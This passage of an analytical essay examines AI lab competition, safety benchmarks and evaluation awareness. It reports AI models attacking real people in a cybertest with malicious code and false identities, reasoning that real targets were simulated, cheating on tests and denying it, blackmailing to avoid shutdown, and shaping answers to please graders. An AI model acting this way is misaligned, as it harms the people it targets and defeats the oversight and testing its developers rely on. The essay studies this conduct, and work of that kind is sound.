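Competition may also shrink the difference that F2 relies on. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition makes every frontier developer underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. If he is right, a careful company may invest more than a careless one and still invest far too little.

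Benton gives examples from both kinds of company. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, but he puts this partly down to luck. A handful of incidents can't establish which company is safer, since companies differ in how many agents they run, how closely they watch them and how much they disclose. But the incidents do show that a company's concern about safety doesn't guarantee that its models will behave safely.

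Anthropic's safety staff also don't say that they have solved the main problem. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with Coxon the day after Coxon resigned. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. Amodei could accept this and still defend F2, which requires only a difference between developers. But the argument as a whole requires that difference to be large enough to outweigh whatever speed the careful company adds to the race.

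Bengio also writes that safety efforts inside the companies are not slowing the race enough because they "sometimes conflict with" the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Nielsen objected to alignment work for nearly the opposite reason, that it helps companies ship. Both can be right about different projects, since only work that might delay a release conflicts with shipping. A company could therefore do a lot of the safety work that speeds it up and too little of the work that would slow it down, even if everyone on its safety team were sincere.

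### What keeping up costs

Shaya Zarkesh makes the most detailed case against F4. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a team that built tools for its researchers, and left about three months before he published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), which he updated on 1 December. He believes that the founders were sincere and that the company attracts altruistic people, but he worries that this altruism makes it easier to justify compromising on safety. People who think their company is more likely to do good than its rivals have a moral reason to keep it ahead. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

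In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic's strategy changed accordingly. Its leaders were at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later they meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually they came to think they should push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build improved versions of themselves. Zarkesh also lists policies that Anthropic abandoned because of competition. For example, it reversed a decision to stop offering "zero data retention", which makes misuse harder to find because the AI company keeps no record of what a customer's staff send to its models.

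He believes that Anthropic has sped up the race in three ways: by advancing the frontier, by giving Chinese developers stronger models to learn from through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement. He had a good view of the first from inside the company. His evidence for the third is weaker because it concerns what other companies would have done without Anthropic, though he has talked to many employees of those companies since he left.

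Zarkesh is more troubled by the effect on cooperation. Anthropic justifies advancing the frontier largely by saying that it does not trust others to lead, so its staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of their competitors. If they thought better of OpenAI, they would find their own acceleration harder to defend. Coxon also told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. But he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which is hard to reconcile with Zarkesh's account. Zarkesh had more time to watch policies change, having been at Anthropic for nearly two years to Coxon's four months.

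The race model by Armstrong and colleagues can show why distrust matters so much. In the earlier example, with an enmity of 1, team A could keep a safety level of 0.3 because team B was 0.3 behind. If a third team enters only 0.1 behind team A, the highest safety level A can keep is 0.1 divided by the newcomer's enmity.

| Newcomer's enmity | A's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | 0.3 | 70% |
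| One-third or less | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

Distrust has the same effect as enmity here. A newcomer that doesn't mind who wins, but believes A's precautions are only half as good as they are, will undercut A in the same cases as one with an enmity of 0.5. A company whose founders think nobody else will act responsibly could therefore make the race more dangerous even if they want nothing for themselves. The newcomer could make up for this by inventing precautions that slow teams down less and sharing them. To bring A back to a safety level of 0.3, a newcomer with an enmity of 1 would have to cut the slowdown by two-thirds for every team.

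Gan's model gives another estimate of how much risk a new lab adds. The chance of catastrophe was 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures imply that a third lab would have to reduce the danger in every month of the race by about 45% to keep the overall risk at 53%. It would have to do so at its rivals' labs as well as its own, without tempting anyone to speed up. A fourth lab would need a reduction of only about 17% to keep the risk at 75%.

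These standards are demanding, but they assume that the careful company adds a competitor to the race. If it replaces a careless company instead, the number of competitors stays the same and F4 is much easier to satisfy. Anthropic looks more like an addition, because its founders left OpenAI and OpenAI continued without them. But if they had stayed, they might have made OpenAI faster, and another group might have seen the same commercial opportunity a year or two later.

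### Which practices did rivals copy?

Neither model includes influence, which is half of F3 and the point of a race to the top. The best example of a practice that spread is the safety framework. Anthropic introduced one in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic's example probably helped, but the group that later became METR had also promoted the idea, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to promise to publish frameworks.

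The promise to stop development alone has not spread among AI companies. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks, as The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports. Rivals presumably felt little pressure to adopt a rule that its best-known supporter had dropped. Publishing a framework is easy for a company and reassures governments and customers, while stopping alone could lose it the lead. Two cases are too few to show whether other practices follow this pattern, but if they do, leading by example will spread the easy precautions and leave out those that would slow companies down.

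Several steps that require greater sacrifice are too recent to judge. Zarkesh gives Anthropic much credit for bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. In November OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text. These figures are a rough guide to the models' underlying ability and are among the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Zarkesh calls their publication "a true olive branch", because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He also acknowledges that OpenAI may favour a way of pacing development that suits its own position.

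He thinks setting an example works poorly between companies that do not trust each other. He wants Amodei and Altman to talk directly instead of communicating through essays and social media posts, according to Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*. Amodei no longer relies on example alone. His proposals for legislation include evaluators who work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If a law required this, rivals would have to adopt the practice whether or not the example persuaded them.

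Some people in the AI safety community want a frontier company to send a much stronger signal by shutting down. They think governments would then believe its warnings and other companies would see that someone was prepared to stop. One advocate has conceded that this would probably not produce good regulation by itself. Shutting down would also end any influence the company had as a competitor, which is why people who accept F3 find the idea so unattractive.

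### Should safety researchers work there?

An individual researcher faces a smaller decision than a founder. Bengio asks researchers he trained, and others who built on his work, to leave the frontier companies if they put safety first. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, especially access to far more information and resources than the public has. He is also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. It has more than $200 million in commitments from the governments of Canada and Germany, but he writes that it lacks time and people.

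Access is the strongest reason for a safety researcher to stay at an AI company while the companies keep so much secret. Benton describes the frontier as "invisible to everyone outside the companies" and says a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He saw this secrecy as a reason to leave and work on independent checks. If outside evaluators get the same access as employees, researchers will have less reason to join a company to study its strongest models. Until then, someone has to be inside to notice what is going wrong, though noticing helps only if that person can delay a release or tell somebody who can.

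The other common reason for staying is that a less careful person would take the job. Benton says many safety researchers feel caught between this possibility and the risk of taking part in enormous harm. The strength of this reason depends on the job. Coxon and Zarkesh had worked on making models more capable. If people like them leave, the company slows down a little unless it can fully replace them, in which case little changes except the character of the staff. Benton worked on safety, so his departure could leave the company just as fast and slightly less careful. An argument that persuades a capabilities researcher to quit may therefore be a poor one for a safety researcher, unless the safety researcher's work mainly helps the company ship products or could do more good elsewhere.

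People who study these risks closely have both left and joined Anthropic. Benton left for METR, while Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining the company after about seven years investigating questions about AI and the future at the funder Open Philanthropy.

Staying can also make people reluctant to criticise. *What just happened?*, an essay on the AI safety community, describes a circle of people who accepted arguments about how to make advanced AI go well and were committed to almost never objecting when others misused those arguments. It adds the community hardly criticised AI companies until recently. Zarkesh found his own motivated reasoning hard to see until he left, and says people whose identity rests on doing good find it especially painful to think their work may be harmful. People who leave may likewise be motivated to believe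 they were right to go.

Staff have become more outspoken. In August 2026, 1,376 people who work on frontier AI signed an open letter warning that progress might outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. At least a quarter signed anonymously. The passage quoted in Deseret News (2026) says that society "may need the option to buy time", which is more cautious than the newspaper's summary of the request as a call to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers the letter unmistakable evidence that many employees expect automated AI research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what might follow.

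The letter weakens the claim that insiders can do nothing. A company can replace one safety researcher, but it would struggle to replace several hundred experienced people at once. Staff who stay therefore have some power if they act together, and they lose it by resigning one at a time. Coxon makes a related appeal when he asks lab researchers whether they should put their heads down or take the moment "to call for different conditions".

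The companies have said less in direct reply. Anthropic had issued no corporate response when The Next Web reported Coxon's resignation, and it declined to comment on Zarkesh's letter, according to Faisal. But in his first essay on pacing, published within a week of the resignation, Amodei conceded part of the critics' case. He had become convinced that investing in safety was not enough and that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that safety can keep up, though he did not concede that careful people should stop building AI.

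### Would AI have advanced as fast without them?

The dispute is hard to settle because no one knows how fast AI would have advanced without these companies. The events of 2022 offer some evidence that both sides can use. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and by 2021 Google had a capable chatbot that it had not released to the public. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and within months Google and Anthropic had released their own chatbots.

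This sequence supports F1, since Anthropic's restraint did not keep chatbots off the market for long. It also counts against F4, since OpenAI ended that restraint, and Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google to go first. Without OpenAI, Google might have held back for longer. Nobody can say how much longer, because another start-up might have released a chatbot instead, and the researchers who built ChatGPT would have worked elsewhere.

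Anthropic's effect is even harder to isolate. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have argued for caution there, as they had before, or their research might have made OpenAI faster. Competition from Claude may have pushed OpenAI to hurry, but OpenAI was also competing with Google. Industry-wide measures, such as spending on chips or the length of tasks that models can complete, do not show how much of the increase each company caused.

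Two events in 2026 come closer to an experiment. In June the White House forced Anthropic to take two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide, as The Next Web notes, and Anthropic has since delayed a large training run. If OpenAI and Google eased off in response, that would suggest Anthropic had been pushing them to move faster. If they kept to their schedules, that would suggest they had other reasons for their pace. But rivals might also slow down because they share Anthropic's worries, or speed up to win its customers. Their planning records would help separate these explanations, but outsiders rarely see them.

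Even if we knew exactly how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of these companies, much of the question would remain open. Some people in the safety community think it was better for early language models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 to arrive sooner, while they were weak enough to serve as a warning. Others credit the companies' leaders with making extinction risk a respectable subject, since officials who would have ignored an academic listened to the head of an AI company. Someone who values these effects highly could think them worth having even if Anthropic and OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a year, unless they expect alignment research would have succeeded in the lost year.

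Judging a company's past also does not settle what it should do next. Even if founding Anthropic was a mistake, closing it now could make things worse if its researchers and customers went to less careful rivals. Zarkesh no longer thinks the world is clearly better off for Anthropic's existence, but he thinks the company is in an extraordinary position to influence what happens. He doubts whether a company that believes it must lead could support a common rule that made it lose the lead. People who hold F1 to F4 for the sake of safety ought to accept such a rule if it made the whole industry safer, because their reason for keeping up was that nothing else would restrain the other companies.

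## How good results on today's tests can mislead

The complacency chain begins with visible successes (C1), which people treat as evidence about later systems (C2). Many of those successes are test results, and a good result may not show that even the tested system is safe, let alone a stronger one. A supposed safety test may measure general ability, the model may detect that it is being tested, or training may have removed the signs of a fault without fixing it.

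### Safety scores that track ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether the models that do best on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) are simply the most capable ones. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They checked for it in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
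2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 tests on which the models differed most. A model's value on that combination is its capabilities score. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the test results.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the order is identical, and −100% means that it is reversed.

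The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A safety benchmark that correlates with general ability at a similar level is therefore about as distinct from it as one ability test is from another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
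| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people of different groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

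"Safetywashing" found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely correlated with models' general capabilities. A developer can raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a larger model. Google DeepMind, for example, had reported results on part of a bias test called BBQ as a measure of safety. The questions in that part contain the information needed to answer them, and the test's creators had included them only for comparison. Scores on these questions had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous questions that were meant to reveal bias.

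The study's example of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, shows how ability gets into a safety score. One common measure is the Brier score, on which lower is better. For a model that always reports the same confidence c and is right a share a of the time, it comes to

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is the calibration error, and the second depends only on accuracy. A model that is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is always certain and is right 90% of the time is overconfident but has a better score of 0.10. Across language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 20.1%.

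A high correlation does not make a good result false, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect however its developer achieved it. The companies that train the most capable models may also do the most safety training, which would produce a correlation even if a benchmark measured something separate from capability. This cannot fully explain TruthfulQA's correlation, which was still 69.7% among models that had not been through chat training. The figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommended repeating the analysis as training methods change.

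The correlation does undermine the inference that a model with a better score is less dangerous overall. Among the same models, knowledge useful for weapons rose with capability. Someone who saw only the ETHICS and TruthfulQA results would have concluded that the newest models were the safest, even though they could also do the most harm if misused.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing what a model can do is easier than testing whether it will misbehave when it has the chance. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, describes tests of the second kind as "still nascent". These tests are even harder when a model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that seem real, never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and recognises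 80% of tests. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 2% of test runs. If the model learns to recognise 95% of tests, the figure will fall to 0.5%, although the model is no safer.

Anthropic has sometimes refused to rely on its own good results because a model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. In October 2025 it decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The model had often said that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, voiced such suspicions significantly more often than its predecessors.

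Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 has the most detailed measurements. (A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model.) In one test, a computer system was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner. Mythos 5 called this "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the "correct" behaviour would be, and decided to alert someone without intervening itself. It may well do the same in a real pharmacy, but the result can't establish that because the model treated the scenario as a test.

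Models do not always say when they suspect a test, so Anthropic also used other methods to detect suspicion. It measured patterns of internal activity associated with being tested, used another tool to translate internal activity into words, and asked the model afterwards how artificial the situation had seemed. All of these methods found high rates of awareness, although they agreed with one another only weakly. More contrived scenarios aroused more suspicion, and those based on real coding sessions aroused the least. Some important dangers are hard to stage without contrivance. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, for example, a purchasing assistant is asked to buy weapons-grade nuclear material. A model might also suspect a test if it received that request in real use, in which case its suspicion during the test would matter less, but Anthropic had no comparable real cases to check.

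Anthropic was still "fairly confident" that it could detect major alignment problems in Mythos 5. When its researchers suppressed the internal signs of awareness, the model's behaviour generally changed little. Earlier models had also behaved in real use much as the tests predicted. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was about as well aligned as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly behind Claude Mythos Preview and ahead of all its other earlier models.

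### AISI's test of Mythos 5

Less than seven weeks after Anthropic published that assessment, Mythos 5 began acting against real people during a test at AISI. The task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to find out the most they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* reports 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 122 runs with seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

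The conditions were unusual because, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without going beyond its intended scope. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. It apparently mistook real people for part of a simulation and behaved worse as a result, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that models behave better when they think they are being tested.

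AISI then investigated whether this was an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation without internet access. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

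A tester who had only asked questions would have given Anthropic's Mythos 5 a good result. The ETHICS benchmark has the same limitation, since it measures whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, while MACHIAVELLI measures how a model behaves. A model's answers can also depend on the circumstances. In September 2026 Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models gained access to real systems during its own cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5, which was involved in one of them, was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

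Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers identified favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion allowed the model to carry on.

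They also ran 100 varied scenarios with eight models, again in simulation. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attempting it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
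| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5's perfect score is a poor reason for confidence, because in most cases where the model held back, it saw no practical way to proceed. Its more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did worse. GPT-5.5 may have looked safer because it lacked ability, whereas in the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues criticised, models looked safer as they became more capable.

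Opus 5.5's perfect score may reflect an ability to recognise the test. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it identified one 45% of the time when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for. Anthropic's newer models showed much more awareness, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models were better aligned or better at recognising the test. This makes the newer models' good results harder to trust than Mythos 5's bad result.

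Some bad results are also hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra described its tools' responses as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it might have attacked less often if it had treated the targets as real. AISI's researchers still recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also described real people as simulated.

Similar tests can give very different impressions of the same model. In Anthropic's own simulation of its Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. AISI's figures for the two newer models were 1% and 0.3%. The scenarios and definitions of harm differed, so these results do not contradict each other, but a reader who saw only AISI's figures could be reassured, while one who saw only Anthropic's could be worried.

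Neither set shows how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no case as severe as the four it had already identified. It considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody is telling a model to carry out a cyberattack.

### Faults that training hides

RLHF rewards answers that raters like, so it can remove a fault only if the raters notice it. Critics worry that it "covers up problems" by stopping a model from doing things that look bad, so that people feel safer and nobody looks for a deeper fix. If so, the successes in C1 would partly be hidden failures.

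Anthropic found a mild version of this in Mythos 5. During training, an automated grader scored some of the model's work, and in certain coding exercises the model increasingly took the grader into account. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of this "grader awareness", the model was less likely to flag minor choices as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or say that it had followed the user's instructions. The model seems to have done these things partly to satisfy a grader, though a user might take them as signs of a conscientious assistant.

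The finding is limited. Anthropic studied a slightly different version of the model, saw little grader awareness when its own staff used the model for real coding work, and thought the effects were mainly on style. Suppressing the awareness did not cause any egregious increase in misbehaviour. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to display signs of care, but not that the model concealed a dangerous fault.

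A fault can also escape notice when a model's explanation is persuasive. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the company's own Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic found no increase in this biased reasoning during training, so training may not have caused it. But a company that relied on that monitor would have had no incident on record.

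In his 2023 defence of RLHF, Christiano answered the objection that it "covers up problems". He accepted that some bad behaviour looks fine. But he argued that leaving the visible faults alone would not force anyone to find deeper solutions, because developers who ran into them would simply apply RLHF then, or use a cruder patch. Researchers who wanted to study the faults could still train models without RLHF. They could also train a model with weak raters and use stronger ones to find the bad behaviour the weak raters missed, so in his view RLHF made realistic examples of deception easier to produce.

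This is a good reason not to withhold RLHF in the hope of keeping people worried, but the measurement problem remains, because a patched model can mislead its testers whether or not someone else would have patched it. Christiano may also have underestimated what a serious public failure can do. After its incidents, Anthropic searched its models and training data as far back as the Claude 4 series for the source of the biased reasoning. It found no single cause, but more alignment training reduced the problem on a test kept separate from training, and Anthropic renewed its efforts to remove training tasks that reward misconduct. Mythos 5.1 was already in use by then, so the search for a deeper explanation had not delayed the next model.

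### Who is reassured?

AISI itself is the clearest case of misplaced reassurance in these events. It had allowed internet access because the risk seemed acceptable with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it was too slow to revisit that judgement as models became more capable. It also had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Alignment training seems to have made even expert testers less careful. The misconduct began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not detect it until 28 July. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, and has since tightened its rules on internet access and begun introducing live monitoring.

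Anthropic had drawn a similar inference from past results. In June it thought that models as similar as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 were unlikely to differ suddenly in how well tests predicted their behaviour in real use. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cited an earlier finding that Fable 5, Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, posed "very low" alignment risk, although the June card had called the risk "low". The misconduct at AISI began the next day. Anthropic later wrote of its own incidents that "our pre-release auditing did not warn us" of misalignment that severe. In its card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

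Good test results also seem to have helped widen a release. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners but made Fable 5 generally available, saying its new filters made this safe. In tests, the cybersecurity filters had appeared extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. The decision was not obviously complacent, since Anthropic later found that those filters would have blocked the three incidents of its own that it studied in depth. A developer that takes more risk because it has correctly judged a safeguard is not acting on a false belief.

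None of this shows that a government relaxed a rule because a model tested well. In June the White House ordered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, so whatever its reasons, it did not treat Anthropic's favourable assessment as decisive. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic abandoned safety policies because of competition, which could have had the same effect even if every test had gone badly. The evidence that good results lead to laxer decisions is therefore thin, consisting of one lapse by testers and one wider release that may have been justified. Opinion polls are a better guide to public attitudes than system cards are.

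C1 also leaves out how often the same tests produce bad news. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that, in tests before its public release, the model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. For at least one developer, testing today's models has strengthened the case for slowing down. Anthropic gave the difficulty of building representative tests as one reason it supports slower frontier development.

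Bad test results do not always stop a release, however. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after AISI's tests. AISI had switched off the model's cybersecurity filters for those tests, so OpenAI could reasonably have expected the public version to be safer, but the release still counts against Dai's assumption that leaders wait while a visible problem looks unsolved. Outside tests may also become harder to arrange. Anthropic paused some external cybersecurity evaluations after the incidents, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. With fewer outside tests, officials have to rely more on results from the company that wants to release the model.

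## What today's systems can teach about stronger ones

Premise C3 of the complacency chain is that today's safety successes are poor evidence about later, more capable systems. This premise could be true even if every test result were accurate. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. In a podcast discussion described in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil agreed on much else but disagreed about how much evidence today's AIs, which mostly seem nice, provide about AIs that will vastly outnumber and outthink people.

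### Learning by doing

In his 2023 defence of RLHF, Paul Christiano argued that researchers could hardly make progress on difficult alignment problems before someone had put basic solutions into practice. Few people are persuaded by a warning that RLHF would fail in some subtle way if nobody has yet used RLHF or seen the failure, especially while models still misbehave in cruder ways. Once researchers have fixed the crude faults, the subtle ones are easier to find and take seriously.

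Researchers can also use working systems to test predictions. Christiano believed that much of the earlier alignment research would be necessary only if human feedback proved too expensive, so by showing that it was affordable, researchers learned which problems they could drop. He considered it a completely open empirical question whether models would become deceptively aligned, which means behaving well in training in order to act differently later. He thought existing arguments made this plausible but could not justify 90% confidence in it over 50%.

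Building things also develops skill. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano replied that engineers build complicated things in small steps, and that some of these plans were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. He argued that if alignment researchers avoided everything that made AI more useful, they might do no engineering at all and be unready when they had to put a solution into practice.

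These are good reasons to study today's models, but much of what Christiano hoped to learn would come from the models' failures. C3 is about successes, which are harder to interpret because good behavior may fit both Christiano's expectations and Yudkowsky's, while unexpected misbehavior can refute a theory.

### Faults that wait for an opportunity

Some faults may appear only once a system can hide them or act before anyone can correct it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls situations where an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers can train and test a model on safe inputs, but they need its good behaviour to carry over to dangerous ones, where a failed test could be a catastrophe.

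A good record should reassure people about such faults only to the extent that the record would be less likely if one were coming. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a much stronger model will have one, and developers then fix every visible fault in this year's models. If they were just as likely to succeed whether or not the later fault was coming, the estimate should stay at 50%. If their chance of success was 90% without the later fault and 60% with it, the estimate should fall to 40%. Five independent successes of that kind would bring it down to 12%. But repeated success in fixing visible, correctable faults doesn't really provide independent evidence about a fault that developers can't see or correct.

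Christiano accepted that a model might act against its developers too quickly for them to detect or correct it. He wanted researchers to create small versions of such failures in the laboratory, by giving a model what looked like a chance to get away with misbehaving but was not. This would let them safely test inputs that would otherwise be dangerous, provided the model did not recognise the test, which newer models often do.

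He also doubted that the worst difficulties would arrive at once. Almost all arguments for them applied only to systems beyond human level, he wrote, and it was unclear how far beyond. By November 2026, when he had recently joined OpenAI's board, he saw limits to current methods. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that better grading and fixes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, should help for the next few generations of models. But he gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and hoped AI systems would find the solution themselves. So even this prominent defender of practical work thinks its lessons may not apply to the systems that worry people most.

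### How far safety training carries over

Anthropic has tested whether training in one kind of situation improves behaviour in another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Almost all of the models' alignment training had consisted of chats in which they had no tools. That was enough when people mostly used Claude for conversation, but not once models could act on their own. As C3 predicts, success with one generation of models was a poor guide to the next, though studying the failure showed the researchers what was missing.

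They gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average across the three. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
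| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The first set of examples showed the model doing the right thing in situations very like the test, but it barely helped. Adding reasons worked much better. A set of advice conversations worked as well as the largest set with only one twenty-eighth of the text, even though a human faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Claude drafted each answer in the advice set, then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%.

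Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a much wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best overall in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, so its blackmail score alone would have made the problem look solved.

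Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Although the stories were not about blackmail, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in models that had received little other training. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning. Behaviour in the test scenarios also improved faster when the researchers made training more varied, simply by listing tools the model did not need and changing its instructions.

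All of this is evidence of transfer between situations, but it is much weaker evidence of transfer to more capable systems. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale. They also don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed scoring if other parts of its training rewarded that.

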